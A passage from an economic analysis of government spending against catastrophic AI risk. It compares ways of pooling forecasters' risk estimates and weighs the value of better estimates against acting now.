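The length of the period barely affects the total value of the lives, but it greatly affects yearly spending. If a 1% risk falls within five years, the standard allows a total risk of 0.05%, and meeting it takes 86% of GDP a year. Over 20 years, the standard allows 0.2%, and the required spending falls to 12% of GDP a year.

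Under the proportional rule, the price affects the budget more than most of these inputs do. Switching from a price per person to the price of one programme for everyone cuts the budget by a factor of 38, more than lowering the risk estimate from 10% to 1% does.

### When forecasters disagree

Suppose a government consults two equally credible forecasters. One puts the risk at 0.1% a decade and the other at 10%. The ordinary average of their estimates is 5.05%, while the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1%.

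| What the government does | Risk used | Proportional rule, price per person | Value-of-lives limit | Cost of meeting the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages the two probabilities | 5.05% | 2.9 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| Takes the geometric mean | 1% | 0.5 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Works out a budget for each forecaster and averages the budgets | – | 2.9 | 5.8 | 3.3 |

The choice between the two means changes the value-of-lives limit by a factor of five and a half. The literature on combining forecasts calls the ordinary average linear pooling. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes linear and logarithmic pooling as by far the two most studied methods. Logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean of the odds, which is equivalent to averaging the log-odds (*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, 2024). For these two forecasters it gives 1.04%, close enough to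 1% for this purpose.

The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the ordinary average. Its first argument is that averaging log odds can break the rules of probability. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. Averaging the log odds gives each event 32.5%, which adds up to less than 100%. Rescaling the results fixes the total, but then the pooled probability of an event depends on which other questions the experts answered.

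The post's second argument is closer to the AI case. If one forecaster has the right model and nobody knows which, the correct probability is the average of the forecasts, each weighted by its forecaster's chance of being right. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) proves this and demonstrates it in simulations. Averaging is exact when the two numbers are probabilities under alternative circumstances, only one of which holds. Much of the disagreement about AI has this form, because it is about whether people can control very capable systems.

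A single extremely low estimate also changes the ordinary average less than the geometric mean. Suppose a third forecaster joins the first two and puts the risk at one in a billion. The average falls from 5.05% to 3.4%, and the value-of-lives limit is still 3.8 years of GDP. The geometric mean falls to 0.005%, below even the stricter cut-off, so this one estimate would reduce the budget to zero under every rule. An estimate of exactly zero would have the same effect whatever the other forecasters estimated.

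This resistance has a drawback, which a reply to the post illustrates with a lottery. Nine people say that a ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and the tenth says 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, and anyone who trusted it would waste a lot of money on tickets. Another reply reverses the example. Nine people estimate the chance of catching a virus with a particular genetic sequence by calculating how rare a random sequence would be. The tenth looks the sequence up and finds it belongs to the virus behind Covid-19. The estimates could be identical in both cases, so they alone can't show whether the outlier is ignorant or informed.

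*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) calls logarithmic pooling the most natural method that satisfies external Bayesianity, which means that when new evidence arrives, the result is the same whether each expert updates before the pooling or the group updates afterwards. Commenters on the forum post report that medians and averaged log odds have consistently beaten averaged probabilities on yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site. One commenter simulated experts who watch the same process but stop at different times. Averaging log odds did better there too, because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from experts who had watched for longer.

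The Metaculus record is evidence, but only about questions that have been settled. The theoretical conditions for logarithmic pooling also fit the AI case poorly. Tammet and colleagues find the method exact when both sources merely repeat the same evidence, but two such forecasters would not differ by a factor of 100. It is also exact when both started at even odds and exaggerated their evidence enough to double their log odds. But few people would start with a 50% chance of extinction before looking at any arguments.

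Tammet and colleagues also cover forecasters who hold separate, independent evidence. In that case they multiply the forecasters' odds and correct for the starting estimate the forecasters shared, so the result depends on that starting estimate as well as the current ones. For example, if one forecaster now estimates 0.1% and the other 10%, and both started at 0.1%, the combined estimate is 10%, because only the second found evidence that changed the estimate. If both started at 10%, the combined estimate is 0.1%, because only the first found such evidence.

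The weight on each forecaster may matter more than the formula. A government that uses the geometric mean for these two forecasters gets a risk of 1%. It would get the same result from an ordinary average if it gave the pessimist a weight of 1 in 11 instead of 1 in 2, which means thinking the pessimist has only about a 9% chance of being right. It would be clearer to argue for that weight directly.

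For a spending decision under the value-of-lives rule, the ordinary average of the probabilities seems better than logarithmic pooling. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* argues that the method should depend on how the user will assess the forecast, and logarithmic pooling goes with a logarithmic score. Under the value-of-lives rule, the value of removing a risk is proportional to its probability, so averaging the two budgets in the table gives the same 5.8 years as averaging the probabilities.

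The cost of meeting the standard, however, rises with the logarithm of the risk, so averaging the two budgets gives 3.3 years, the same as the budget for the geometric mean of the two risks. The government would spend this much on average if it found out who was right before it spent anything. If it has to act without knowing, it needs to cut the average risk from 5.05% to 0.1%, which costs 5.7 years.

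### Better estimates or action now

Under the meet-the-standard rule, perfect knowledge of the risk would save 2.4 years, the difference between 5.7 and 3.3. It is worth less under the value-of-lives rule. The value-of-lives calculation uses Jones's curve, assumes all the risk can be removed, and ignores how the sacrifice grows as budgets become very large, so its amounts are on the high side.

1. Without further knowledge, the government acts on 5.05%. Its best budget is 2.0 years of GDP, and the lives saved are worth 4.5 years, which leaves a net gain of 2.5.
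2. With perfect knowledge, half the time it learns that the risk is 10%, spends 3.0 years and gains a net 7.3. The other half of the time it learns that the risk is 0.1% and spends nothing.
3. The average net gain with perfect knowledge is therefore 3.6 years, so the knowledge is worth about 1.2 years of GDP.

No study will deliver perfect knowledge, but by the same method, research that made the government 80% sure which forecaster was right would still be worth about 0.3 years of GDP, or about 9 trillion dollars. That is far more than any programme of forecasting research would cost.

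The study would not be worth waiting for, though. If the risk is constant over the decade, each year of delay gives up a tenth of the lives saved. That loss is worth about 0.45 years of GDP, more than the value of a study that leaves the government 80% sure. If the danger comes mostly at the end of the decade, a year's wait exposes people to less risk directly but leaves less time to train researchers and build up safety knowledge.

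*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) reaches a similar view without the arithmetic. It compares warnings about AI with those of the engineers who opposed the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Those engineers also had no large statistical trials to draw on. The paper notes that risk managers commonly use imprecise and contested probabilities from expert judgement. Decision-makers can't avoid using such probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options.

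The obvious objection is that anyone could then demand any sum by naming a large enough disaster, however improbable, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny. That is a fair answer for estimates of 1% or 10%, but a weaker one for the superforecasters' 0.05% a decade, though even that estimate implies millions of expected deaths worldwide.

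Better risk estimates are of little use for small budgets because they could hardly change the decision. Shulman and Thornley's 10 billion dollars for AI safety breaks even if it removes 0.0015 percentage points of risk. That is 1.5% of the risk for the forecaster who says 0.1%, and 0.015% for the one who says 10%. Both shares are small enough that either forecaster should support the spending. Jones's suggestion of 100 billion dollars a year breaks even if it removes about 0.04 points over a decade, which is 40% of the first forecaster's risk and 0.4% of the second's. A government that has already spent the smaller sum would therefore gain from better estimates before it commits to the larger one.

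Some unknowns, such as how much risk a given sum removes, may also be easier to estimate than the probability of catastrophe. Researchers can observe whether a method for controlling AI systems works on existing systems, and roughly what it cost to develop. The first few billion dollars of safety research would therefore also produce evidence about how much the next hundred billion could achieve.
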